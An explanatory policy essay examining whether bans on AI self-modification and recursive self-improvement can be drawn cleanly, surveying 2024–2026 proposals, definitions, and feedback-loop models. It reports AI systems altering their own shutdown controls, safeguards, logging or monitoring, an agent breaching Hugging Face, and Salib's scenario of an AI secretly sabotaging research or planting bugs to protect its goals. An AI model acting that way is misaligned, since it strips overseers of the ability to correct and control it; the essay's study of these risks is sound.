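# A ban on AI self-modification and recursive self-improvement: could the line be drawn, and would it be worth its cost?

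## What it means for an AI system to change or improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence helps to produce better artificial intelligence, which then helps to produce something better still. The idea is about sixty years old and remained theoretical for most of that time. Scientists, campaigners and legislators have now proposed banning AI systems from modifying or improving themselves. Whether such a ban could work depends first on what counts as part of "the system" and on who or what has to make the change.

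### The parts of an AI system

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and together the weights determine how the model responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding some of its outputs and penalising others, which is called reinforcement learning. Anyone who wants a different model can therefore change the training data, the training procedure, or the weights themselves.

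Using a finished model doesn't change its weights. When somebody asks it to plan a trip, for example, it draws on what it learned in training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, therefore describes the products of current methods as models with frozen parameters, another word for weights. A chatbot that seems to pick up its user's habits over a long conversation normally has the same weights at the end as at the start. The earlier messages have become part of the text it responds to.

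A model that only answers is not yet an agent. To pursue a goal over many steps it needs a scaffold: the code, prompts, tools and permissions around it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the whole agent at time $t$ as a pair,

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, which they break down into prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$. Control logic includes safety constraints. So the rules that hold an agent back can sit in the same body of editable text and code as the instructions that make it useful. Memory (stored notes that the agent can retrieve later) is worth keeping apart from the rest, because users expect it to change all the time, whereas a change to an agent's permissions is something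 that a person would normally want to approve.

Ren and colleagues also exclude passing states, such as a half-finished plan, which the agent typically discards when the task ends. Discarding the plan leaves no lasting change in the agent, but saving it where the agent will find it in a later session does.

The boundary between training and use is less sharp than this description suggests. Developers keep updating models after release, often by further fine-tuning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, also covers test-time training, in which a system updates its weights during use in response to the current query or session. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents blur the stages of development, validation and deployment, which were once fairly discrete.

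### Four terms that come apart

*Self-modification* is a change to a system's weights, memory, scaffold or training that the system itself makes or decides on. *Self-improvement* is self-modification that makes the system more capable. *Recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, is a loop in which each improvement makes the AI better at producing the next one. A *successor* is a later model that an earlier one helped to design, train or test. In *full RSI*, AI systems design and build their successors with no human involvement.

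These look like four rungs of a ladder, but they aren't. Suppose an assistant writes into its memory that its user prefers kilometres to miles. It has modified itself, and it is no more capable than before. (The user may well find it handier, which shows how slippery "capable" is. Chen and colleagues build the point into their definition of self-improvement: "better" always means better according to some evaluator, whether a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater. With a different evaluator, the same edit may count as progress or as nothing.)

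An agent that works out a routine for collecting wood and saves it for reuse has improved, but it is no better at acquiring the next routine. Ren and colleagues call such a routine an object-level skill because it acts on the task. A meta-level skill acts on the agent itself, for instance by rewriting its prompt or patching its scaffold. An agent that can improve its meta-level skills can get better at improving itself, which creates a loop.

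The third example has a loop but no self-modification. A company's current model writes code that goes into training the next model, while people choose the goals and check the results. No model changes its own weights, memory or scaffold, but each generation may speed up development of the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes roughly this kind of work involving the company's own Claude models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as the standard case, because it analyzes a whole research system, which may include human researchers, rather than an isolated agent. It uses a quantity $\chi$, between 0 and 1, for the share of the potential gain that remains after evaluation, training and deployment. $\chi$ can be high even with many people taking part, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently,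 so human involvement does not by itself keep the loop slow.

RSI therefore need not involve self-modification, despite its name. Genewein and colleagues address this in a footnote, explaining that they use "self" structurally, to mean that the process refers back to itself. This creates a problem for lawmakers, because a ban on self-modification, read literally, could outlaw the note about kilometres while allowing the third example. A ban on RSI would allow the note but restrict the daily work of AI companies.

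The phrase "makes or decides on" needs some care too. Ren and colleagues define self-improvement through an update rule,

$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}\big(\mathcal{A}_{1:t},\ \mathcal{E}(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t}; \Sigma_t, \mathcal{C}_t)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's behaviour, $\mathcal{C}$ the tasks it faces, and $\mathcal{E}$ the process of running it on those tasks to get a signal (a score, a critique, a proposed edit). $\mathcal{U}$ turns the signal into a lasting change. The agent may make this change directly, by editing its own prompts or tools, or indirectly, when an outside optimisation procedure uses the record of its behaviour to adjust the weights. Ren and colleagues count both as self-improvement. By that definition, much ordinary reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a model on its own attempts at mathematics problems, is already self-improvement. Under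 the narrower definition above, it counts only if the system chose the data or started the training run.

Writers on the subject also disagree about what RSI is. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet". Genewein and colleagues apply it to any process in which AI assists its own research and development and the improved AI then assists more. The definition used by the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a policy project, falls between these two. It requires a system to make itself meaningfully more capable by improving its architecture, training process or code, and then to use the improved version to go further. For what Chen and colleagues call open-ended RSI, the system must also alter the criteria or machinery of improvement, with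 no fixed outside standard left to anchor it. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether RSI is happening there, and a bill that used the term without defining it would leave that disagreement unresolved.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to the weak loop

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good opened his paper with the claim that human survival depended on building such a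 machine early, though modern readers tend to meet his argument as a warning. In the argument, the machine designs other machines and does not need to alter itself.

Later programs did alter themselves, on a small scale. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a system that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, which stored its problem-solving rules of thumb as code that it could rewrite and test. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

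Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, took the person out, at least on paper. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code on one condition: it must first prove that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a second routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards,

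$$u = E\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\Big],$$

with $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$ and $T$ the end of the machine's life. The searcher tries out candidate rewrites together with candidate proofs. When it finds a proof that switching now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it stands, the machine switches, and the new code may replace the proof searcher along with everything else. "Leaving the code as it stands" includes the prospect of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes has also beaten the option of waiting.

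The guarantee is strong, but it severely restricts the machine. The machine has to pass over every improvement whose value it cannot prove, however good, and Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. A real machine also has limited time and storage. Genewein and colleagues add that the scheme requires complete self-knowledge, which is difficult for anything built around a trained neural network.

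Agents that rewrite their own code now exist, and they generally rely on weaker evidence than proof. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from formal verifiers at the top to a system's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom, and they find stronger demonstrated self-improvement where the signal ranks higher. They also sort systems into three groups by who checks the improvement. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit the outcomes and control release. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all of the work they surveyed falls in the second group. They acknowledge that the survey may miss the most advanced cases, because companies' internal practice is visible only through what the companies publish.

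Genewein and colleagues draw a related distinction between weak loops and fully autonomous ones. They think weak loops are arguably already running, with people still involved. Programs search for better network designs, tune training settings and help lay out chips, and language models help write research code. Full autonomy over a wide range of abilities could have much more dramatic effects, perhaps even hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as capability rises. The loop could also stall because tests of quality fail to keep pace with the systems or because each round requires far more resources than the last. They leave the question open, which seems right given how poorly anyone understands the dynamics.

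Their account also broadens what can contribute to a self-improvement loop. Besides better code and designs, it includes reusable products of AI work, such as software tools, proofs and stored notes, and the gains that groups of agents make when they specialise. This is a reasonable description of how capability accumulates, but it would be unworkable as the basis of a ban, since almost any useful document an AI system writes might save a later system some effort.

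### What a clean line would be

A bright-line prohibition forbids an act outright, without weighing harms and benefits case by case. For example, a driver just over a fixed blood-alcohol limit is guilty even if he drove perfectly well, and the police can establish this with a breath test, without judging how carefully he drove. A duty to "drive with due care" tracks the danger more closely but leaves much more room for dispute.

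Here, a clean line is one that catches the dangerous cases, spares the ordinary ones, and would lead two honest inspectors with the same evidence to the same verdict. A rule can easily meet some of these conditions but not all. Inspectors could easily apply "No AI system may write to its own storage", but it would ban the note about kilometres. "No AI system may set off an intelligence explosion" would spare everything ordinary, but inspectors could hardly agree that someone had broken it until it was too late to matter.

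Inspectors might disagree about how to classify a system, which is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues were sorting published papers, and no company was trying to hide anything from them, yet they still report borderline papers in every category. A single annotator did the classifying and correcting, so the survey doesn't measure how often a second one would have agreed. An inspector inside an AI company would have to judge unpublished systems that change from week to week, and the verdict could stop a product.

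Four kinds of activity will serve as hard cases for candidate rules. The first is continual learning, which changes a model's weights in response to new experience after its release and may amount to routine maintenance. The second is updating an agent's memory, which leaves the weights unchanged. The memory can store anything from a user's preferred units to a working method that makes the agent better at its next job.

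The third case is a change to the scaffold, the code around the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) accepts that frozen weights plausibly set an ultimate limit on what a system can do, but argues that they are not sufficient evidence that its capabilities are fixed, because the scaffold can still change. Weights and scaffold can also change together. *SIA* (2026) presents a system that, given a task and a way to check answers, improves both without further human intervention. The last case is AI-assisted AI research, in which a model helps build its successor and may never alter itself.

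## The prohibitions proposed so far and their wording

Most of the proposals to ban self-improving AI are only a sentence or two long, and none had become law by early December 2026. The one that addresses self-improvement most directly is a bill planned by the American congressman Ro Khanna, known to the public only through press accounts of a summary. Small differences in wording therefore matter a good deal, because there is little else to interpret.

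### The scientists' red lines

The earliest influential wording comes from Beijing, in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The signatories proposed that no system "should be able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. The ban would cover both exact copies and the creation of new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities".

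That addition extends the rule to successors, so an AI that built a better AI without altering itself would still break it. A model that only writes some of the training code for the next one probably wouldn't, because it works with substantial human assistance.

The phrase "should be able to" makes this a rule about what a system can do, whether or not it ever does. An agent has the ability as soon as someone gives it permission to edit its own prompt. IDAIS would require developers to show, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the line. Governments would register models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability, and countries would open their markets only to countries whose domestic rules met a common standard. The prohibition has no end date. The signatories also called for methods to put the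 red lines into operation before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them, so they evidently didn't think an inspector could apply their sentence as written.

A version of it reappeared eighteen months later, though only in the questions and answers accompanying the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and two partner organisations launched the call during the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, with more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates. The call is for governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, but it does not specify any. The questions and answers give several examples, including a prohibition on developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

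The organisers credit this example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it differs from the Beijing wording. It adds "significantly" and drops both the requirement of human assistance and the sentence about creating new systems. An AI that designed a more capable successor on its own would plainly breach the Beijing rule, but under the later one its developer could argue that the AI had improved something other than itself. The organisers say that they don't endorse any specific red line and that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions.

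When they posted the call on the forum LessWrong, readers immediately raised this gap. One pointed out that AI companies already use AI to write research code, help with hardware design and run evaluations, and asked whether the line would have to cover only fully autonomous self-improvement. If so, a company could comply by having a person approve the AI's decisions without reviewing them, which might not slow anything down much. The same reader wondered about restricting measured ability on long real-world tasks, such as running a small business, instead of research methods. Another reader objected that a ban on self-replication might catch evolutionary algorithms, which are ordinary programs that copy and vary candidate solutions to a problem. A third replied that copying inside a contained program is quite different from software that spreads itself across the internet. That is surely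 right, but the published example would have to be amended to include the distinction.

### The appeals of September 2026

Several public figures took up the idea within three weeks. On 11 September the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the *Global Call*, called for a ban on fully autonomous RSI. The words "fully autonomous" answer the first LessWrong reader's question in the narrow sense, since the ban would not cover any loop in which people still do a real part of the work.

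Three days later the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, called on countries to press companies to limit their use of RSI at once, until researchers have done the work needed to make it safe. This is the paraphrase in Brakel (2026), *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. Mark Brakel endorsed the appeal on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, where he is policy director. A limit is weaker than a ban, and a company could claim to have complied by using RSI slightly less. But the appeal as paraphrased is also broader, because it has no exception for human approval and isn't confined to full autonomy. When the limit would end depends on a scientific judgement, and Brakel doesn't specify who would make it.

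Brakel was responding to "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a joint statement by heads of state that appeared on the Finnish president's website in late September. He said the leaders accepted that companies cannot manage the risks alone, and that world leaders had called for an international governance institution. He praised these as first steps, then said governments should also adopt the limit on RSI, which suggests that the heads of state had not included one. He also urged investment in hardware verification (ways to check what AI chips are doing) so that a later agreement could bind both China and the United States.

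### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna, a Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, announced his bill on 28 September 2026 by giving a summary to CNBC. The fullest public account is *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), though Stan had not seen the bill. She writes that the act would ban models that recursively self-improve (the recursion clause) and models that, acting on their own, change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls (the controls clause). The ban would last until federal guardrails existed and an agency had approved the activity, so it amounts to a moratorium followed by licensing.

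The scope of the recursion clause depends on whether it bans only self-improvement without human involvement, and the press accounts differ on this. In Stan's version, "on their own" belongs to the controls clause. Common Dreams, working from the same CNBC interview, describes a ban on recursive AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives "without human input", which seems to apply the condition to the whole ban. If the condition applies to the recursion clause, the clause forbids full RSI, which Anthropic said in June had not arrived, so it would stop nothing today. If it doesn't, the clause could reach the weak loops, with people still involved, that are arguably running already, and so stop a large part of the industry's daily work.

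Khanna appears to intend the narrow reading. In a television interview the day before the announcement, covered in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he described the target as "AI that can train itself" and no longer has human beings training it. He added that nobody can build this yet, and that governments should act before anybody can. His description is clearer than "recursively self-improve", but read literally it already fits SIA, the research system mentioned earlier that changes its own weights and scaffold. Khanna presumably has something much larger in mind, but the bill would need wording that limits the ban to such systems.

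The controls clause is better drafted because applying it does not require deciding whether a change made the system more capable, or whether one improvement led to another. An inspector could compare the shutdown code and permissions before and after a change, then check the logs to see whether a person or the AI made it. The clause's weakness is the term "core objectives". If an agent's objective is written in its prompt, the inspector can compare the two versions. But much of what a model tends to pursue comes from training and is spread across its weights, so there is no text to compare, and any further training might shift it slightly.

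The controls clause, as Stan reports it, also seems to have a gap because it omits logging and safeguards in general. The act would create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. Unless logging counts as containment, an AI that switched off its own logs would fall outside the clause, even though an engineer who did the same could go to prison. The omission may be an accident of the summary, and it would be easy to fix.

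Other provisions would affect enforcement of the ban. A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of models, with a focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. People who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. The reported summary does not specify whether the ban itself would bind only those large companies or also a university group running a small self-modifying agent. It also leaves unclear who would be liable if a model altered its shutdown controls without any human intending it.

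Khanna has announced a plan to introduce the bill, but no news report up to early December 2026 appears to record that he has done so. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press survey of AI legislation from that week, covers Sanders's proposal but not Khanna's. On 4 December Khanna spoke at an unofficial hearing held by House Democrats. According to IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*, he listed a "global pause on RSI" among five principles for a treaty with China, conceded that a comprehensive treaty would not come soon with Donald Trump in the White House, and turned to measures he thought would be quicker. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the present session ends in early January 2027, so the act would in practice have to be introduced in the next session, which Democrats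 will control.

Another Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, then running for the Senate in Michigan, also included a ban on RSI in a platform he published in October. Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* explains the term as AI models developing more sophisticated versions of themselves. That describes AI building its successors, which is different from Khanna's AI that trains itself.

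### Bills that mention self-modification without banning it

Some American bills treat a system's changes to itself as a warning sign. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after certain incidents. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says these include an AI altering its safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring mechanism, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The triggers are similar to Khanna's controls clause, but they also cover monitoring. "Without authorisation" is a more useful test than "on its own", since a company may well want an agent to adjust some of its restrictions within agreed bounds.

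But the act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earn at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it also covers only systems offered to third parties, and counts only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The breach that prompted the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The third-party condition would be awkward in any law on self-improvement, because a company would most naturally set a model to work on its successor before selling the model to anyone. The bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended.

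Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a less restrictive Senate bill, which would set up a programme to assess advanced systems, including any that might modify themselves to get round human control. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it, would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems research and develop later models autonomously. Federal evaluators could ask companies for their internal figures, including estimates of work completed without human review. Enforcing a ban on full recursive self-improvement would require the same figures, so the monitoring bill could lay the groundwork for one, even if its sponsor never intends that.

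The most prominent alternative from within the industry is a delay. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence*.

### Bans defined by capability

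Another way to avoid the problem is to ban a kind of system, however it was created. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines artificial superintelligence in two alternative ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying such a system.

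This definition doesn't depend on self-improvement. The permanent ban would allow a company to run a fully autonomous self-improvement loop as long as the resulting systems stayed below the superintelligence threshold, and it would prohibit a superintelligence built by human engineers. Khanna, who supports the bill, said it would specifically target recursive self-improving AI, according to IANS, but the sponsors' summary doesn't contain that term.

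The wording of the capability line is also loose. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the definition as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, while the summary has "match or exceed" and "a broad range". A system that equals human experts in law, programming and mathematics but is poor at most other things would arguably qualify under the summary's wording and clearly fail to qualify under the newspaper's. The bill would also restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence, which raises the question of successors again, because a good enough programming assistant might help to create almost anything.

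A temporary pause would take effect before the permanent ban. It would cover systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new federal department would adjust each year. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released, until that department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. This is the strictest rule proposed so far for changes to weights. It applies whether a person or an AI decided on the change, and whether or not the change was an improvement. But the word "modified" may not cover changes to memory or scaffold, since an agent that saves a note to itself has modified the system only if the system includes its notes. The pause would not stop agents below the threshold from rewriting themselves.

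The sponsors propose up to twenty years in prison for individuals and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the prison terms are for reckless violations by certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, and the sponsors introduced it three weeks later as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, so the bill has little prospect of becoming law while Trump is president. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel presented a proposal that also targets superintelligence.

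### The wordings side by side

| Proposal | What it would forbid or limit | Exception | Duration | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | AI able to copy or improve itself, or to create systems of similar or greater ability | Explicit human approval and assistance | No end date | Scientists' statement |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | AI capable of replicating or significantly improving itself (an example only) | Explicit human authorisation | No end date | Campaign for an international agreement by the end of 2026 |
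| Türk's appeal, as Brakel reports it, September 2026 | Companies' use of RSI, which they would have to limit | None reported | Until research has made RSI safe | Appeal to governments |
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, as Stan reports it | Models that recursively self-improve; models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls | Approval by a federal agency, once guardrails exist | Until both conditions hold | Announced 28 September; no reported introduction |
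| Permanent ban in the bill by Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, however anyone produces it | None reported | Permanent | In committee in both chambers |
| Pause in the same bill, as The Standard reports it | Training, modifying or fine-tuning systems above $10^{25}$ operations; deploying unreleased ones | None reported | Until a new department has its staff and rules | In committee in both chambers |

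### Four words without definitions

It is unclear in most of these texts what counts as an AI modifying "itself". Khanna's bill, as reported, concerns models, and strictly speaking an agent that rewrites its tool code while its weights stay frozen has not changed its model. Yet containment and shutdown controls normally sit outside the weights, so the bill's controls clause makes sense only if a model's own parts include its scaffold. A court that read the recursion clause the same way would have to count edits to prompts and tools as changes to the model. Companies also run many copies of one model at once, and if one copy rewrites another's instructions, it isn't clear whether the model has modified itself or only worked on a different agent. Only the Beijing statement partly addresses this, by covering the creation of new systems of similar ability.

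A ban on "improvement" requires an evaluator to judge whether a change is an improvement. The definition by Chen and colleagues includes one, but none of the proposals names one. If an edit made an agent faster at programming but less reliable at refusing dangerous requests, a company could show an inspector a safety test on which the agent had got worse and deny that it had improved. A ban defined by capability would still require a test, but inspectors would measure one version instead of comparing two. The controls clause avoids this problem because it applies to any change the AI makes to its shutdown controls, good or bad.

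"Significantly" appears only in the *Global Call*'s example, where it does useful work. Without some threshold, an assistant that saved a handy shortcut would break the rule. With one, somebody has to decide what to measure and over what period. If an agent makes ten successive edits, each of which raises its performance by 3 per cent, no single edit looks like much, but together they come to

$$1.03^{10} \approx 1.34,$$

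a gain of about a third. A rule that judged each edit separately would miss it. A rule that added them up would need a starting point, and a company that released a new version every few weeks could argue that each release was a new starting point.

The proposals also differ on who must give approval. The Beijing statement requires it from a human, apparently any human, so a company could start a self-improvement run with the approval of one of its own engineers, provided that its staff also gave some assistance. Under Khanna's bill, the company would have to wait for approval from a federal agency. The texts also don't specify whether the person approves a single change, a training run or a whole research programme. An engineer who signs off on a month of automated experiments has, in a sense, given explicit approval to changes that nobody has yet seen.

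## The argument for a ban, premise by premise

The proposals differ over what to forbid, but any case for forbidding it has to run roughly as follows:

1. AI can come to do most of the work of improving AI.
2. The gains feed back into research strongly enough to make progress accelerate.
3. Progress then outruns testing and oversight, and flaws may pass from one generation of models to the next.
4. The resulting harm may be irreversible.
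5. Forbidding the loop is more reliable than managing it.

The first four claims describe a danger. Somebody could accept all of them and still prefer licences or better tests to a prohibition.

### Whether AI will do the research

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave odds of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved, a view he describes as reluctant. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, the vast majority of it AI. The first premise would hold even if people went on supervising while AI did most of the work.

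One reason for doubt is that AI may so far have done only the easy part. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches will fill a lot of baskets on its first day and very few on its second, so a good first day is weak evidence that it can pick the whole tree. The next robot will probably be taller, but the higher branches may also hold fewer apples, in which case it would bring in less than the last one did.

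In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) raises the possibility that a capable AI might not want to improve itself. He applies the standard argument for fearing AI to AI itself. People have reason to fear a machine more capable than they are because it could have almost any goal, because resources and self-preservation help with nearly every goal, and because nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals they intend. An AI about to build something more capable than itself faces the same three problems. Salib writes of an AI's fears and reasons but allows that these may be metaphors. His argument needs only a system that plans towards its goals and so behaves as if it had fears and reasons.

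He gives the example of an AI whose training rewards it for making paperclips. Bending metal earns the reward, so the AI learns to value bending metal. It then trains a successor using the same reward, and the successor finds that casting is faster and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the original AI values bending and now has a stronger rival for the metal. The original AI can't copy its own goals into the successor, because they are spread across its weights in a form that neither people nor the AI can read.

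Whether an AI holds back therefore depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing this risk, improving itself, and making a successor share its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and nobody has worked out how to align a more capable system. He predicts that progress will level off around human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

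The argument mostly fails when people order the improvement, and Salib grants much of this. He accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves, including by running millions of copies of a human-level system together. He also accepts that they might improve AI with narrow systems that have no awareness of having goals, though he doesn't count this as self-improvement. But a ban would have to deal with these cases. When an engineer tells a model to debug the training code for its successor, the model's own interest makes no difference unless it refuses or deliberately does the work badly. Salib also considers the possibility that AIs would spoil researchers' data or plant bugs to stop people from building something dangerous. Even if that turned out for the best, a model that secretly sabotages its developer's research is already out of control. Open refusal would be much less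 worrying, though the developer could try to train it away.

The argument is also weaker for changes to the scaffold, because an agent that writes itself better tools keeps the same weights and so presumably the same learned goals. Salib's case is strongest for an AI that retrains itself without being asked. So if he is right, a ban that covered only AIs acting on their own initiative would forbid what they are least likely to do.

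### Loop gain

The second premise is about how much of each improvement comes back. Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in research ability leads, one development cycle later, to a further gain of $g$ per cent. That second gain leads to a third of $g^2$ per cent, and so on, so for $g$ below 1 the original gain ends up multiplied by

$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}.$$

The multiplier is 2 when $g = 0.5$ and 10 when $g = 0.9$. At $g = 1$ every cycle adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. The multiplier is very sensitive to $g$ when $g$ is close to 1. If a regulator estimated $g$ at 0.9, give or take 0.1, the true multiplier could be anything from 5 to infinity.

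*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* builds a fuller model around a similar threshold, which it writes as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is the boost that a gain in AI capability would give to later research if none of it were lost, $\chi$, as before, is the share that survives evaluation, training and deployment, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which research gets harder as the frontier advances. A small gain grows from cycle to cycle when $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. With $a = 3$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\chi = 0.5$, the value is 0.75. If the laboratory then became better at checking and using its AI's suggestions, so that $\chi$ rose to 0.9 while $a$ and $\sigma$ stayed the same, the value would rise above 1, to 1.35, even though the model was no more capable than before.

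The length of a cycle limits how fast gains can amplify. A small gain can grow at a rate of at most $\ln(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}})/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. With $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = 1.5$ and $\tau$ at six months, the gain takes at least about ten months to double. To outside observers, a loop that had just crossed the threshold would look much like ordinary fast progress.

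The paper then runs the model with different values of $a$. It marks two points on its capability scale, one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, and a higher one for superintelligence. With no feedback, the baseline reaches AGI in 24 years, a figure chosen to fit recent surveys of experts.

| Strength of feedback, $a$ | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
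|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

No one has measured $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$, so the dates mean very little, but the pattern is more informative. With $a = 0.5$ the loop never reaches the threshold, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years early. With $a = 3$ the loop is slightly above the threshold for a while, and the gap between the two milestones shrinks from 72 years to about 12. The worry about having too little time to prepare therefore doesn't depend on the loop being self-amplifying. In all of these runs research eventually becomes so hard that $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ drops below 1, though a scientific breakthrough could start another round.

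The model also covers laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose there are two, and a gain at either one produces a further gain 0.6 times as large there and 0.5 times as large at the other. Together they are self-amplifying, with a value of 1.1 (0.6 + 0.5), but neither is alone, so an inspector who tested each laboratory separately would pass both.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

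Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give rough estimates for the current loop. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. If ideas become harder to find quickly enough, machines able to design better machines need not set off the explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

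Their condition for a self-sustaining loop is that the product of three quantities is above 1: how much faster algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort a more capable AI adds, and how much more capable AI becomes with better algorithms.

They set the first factor at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had been roughly tripling each year. For the third they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Multiplying the computing power used in training by about 2.7 raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. The second factor is the one nobody knows, so they work out how large it would have to be:

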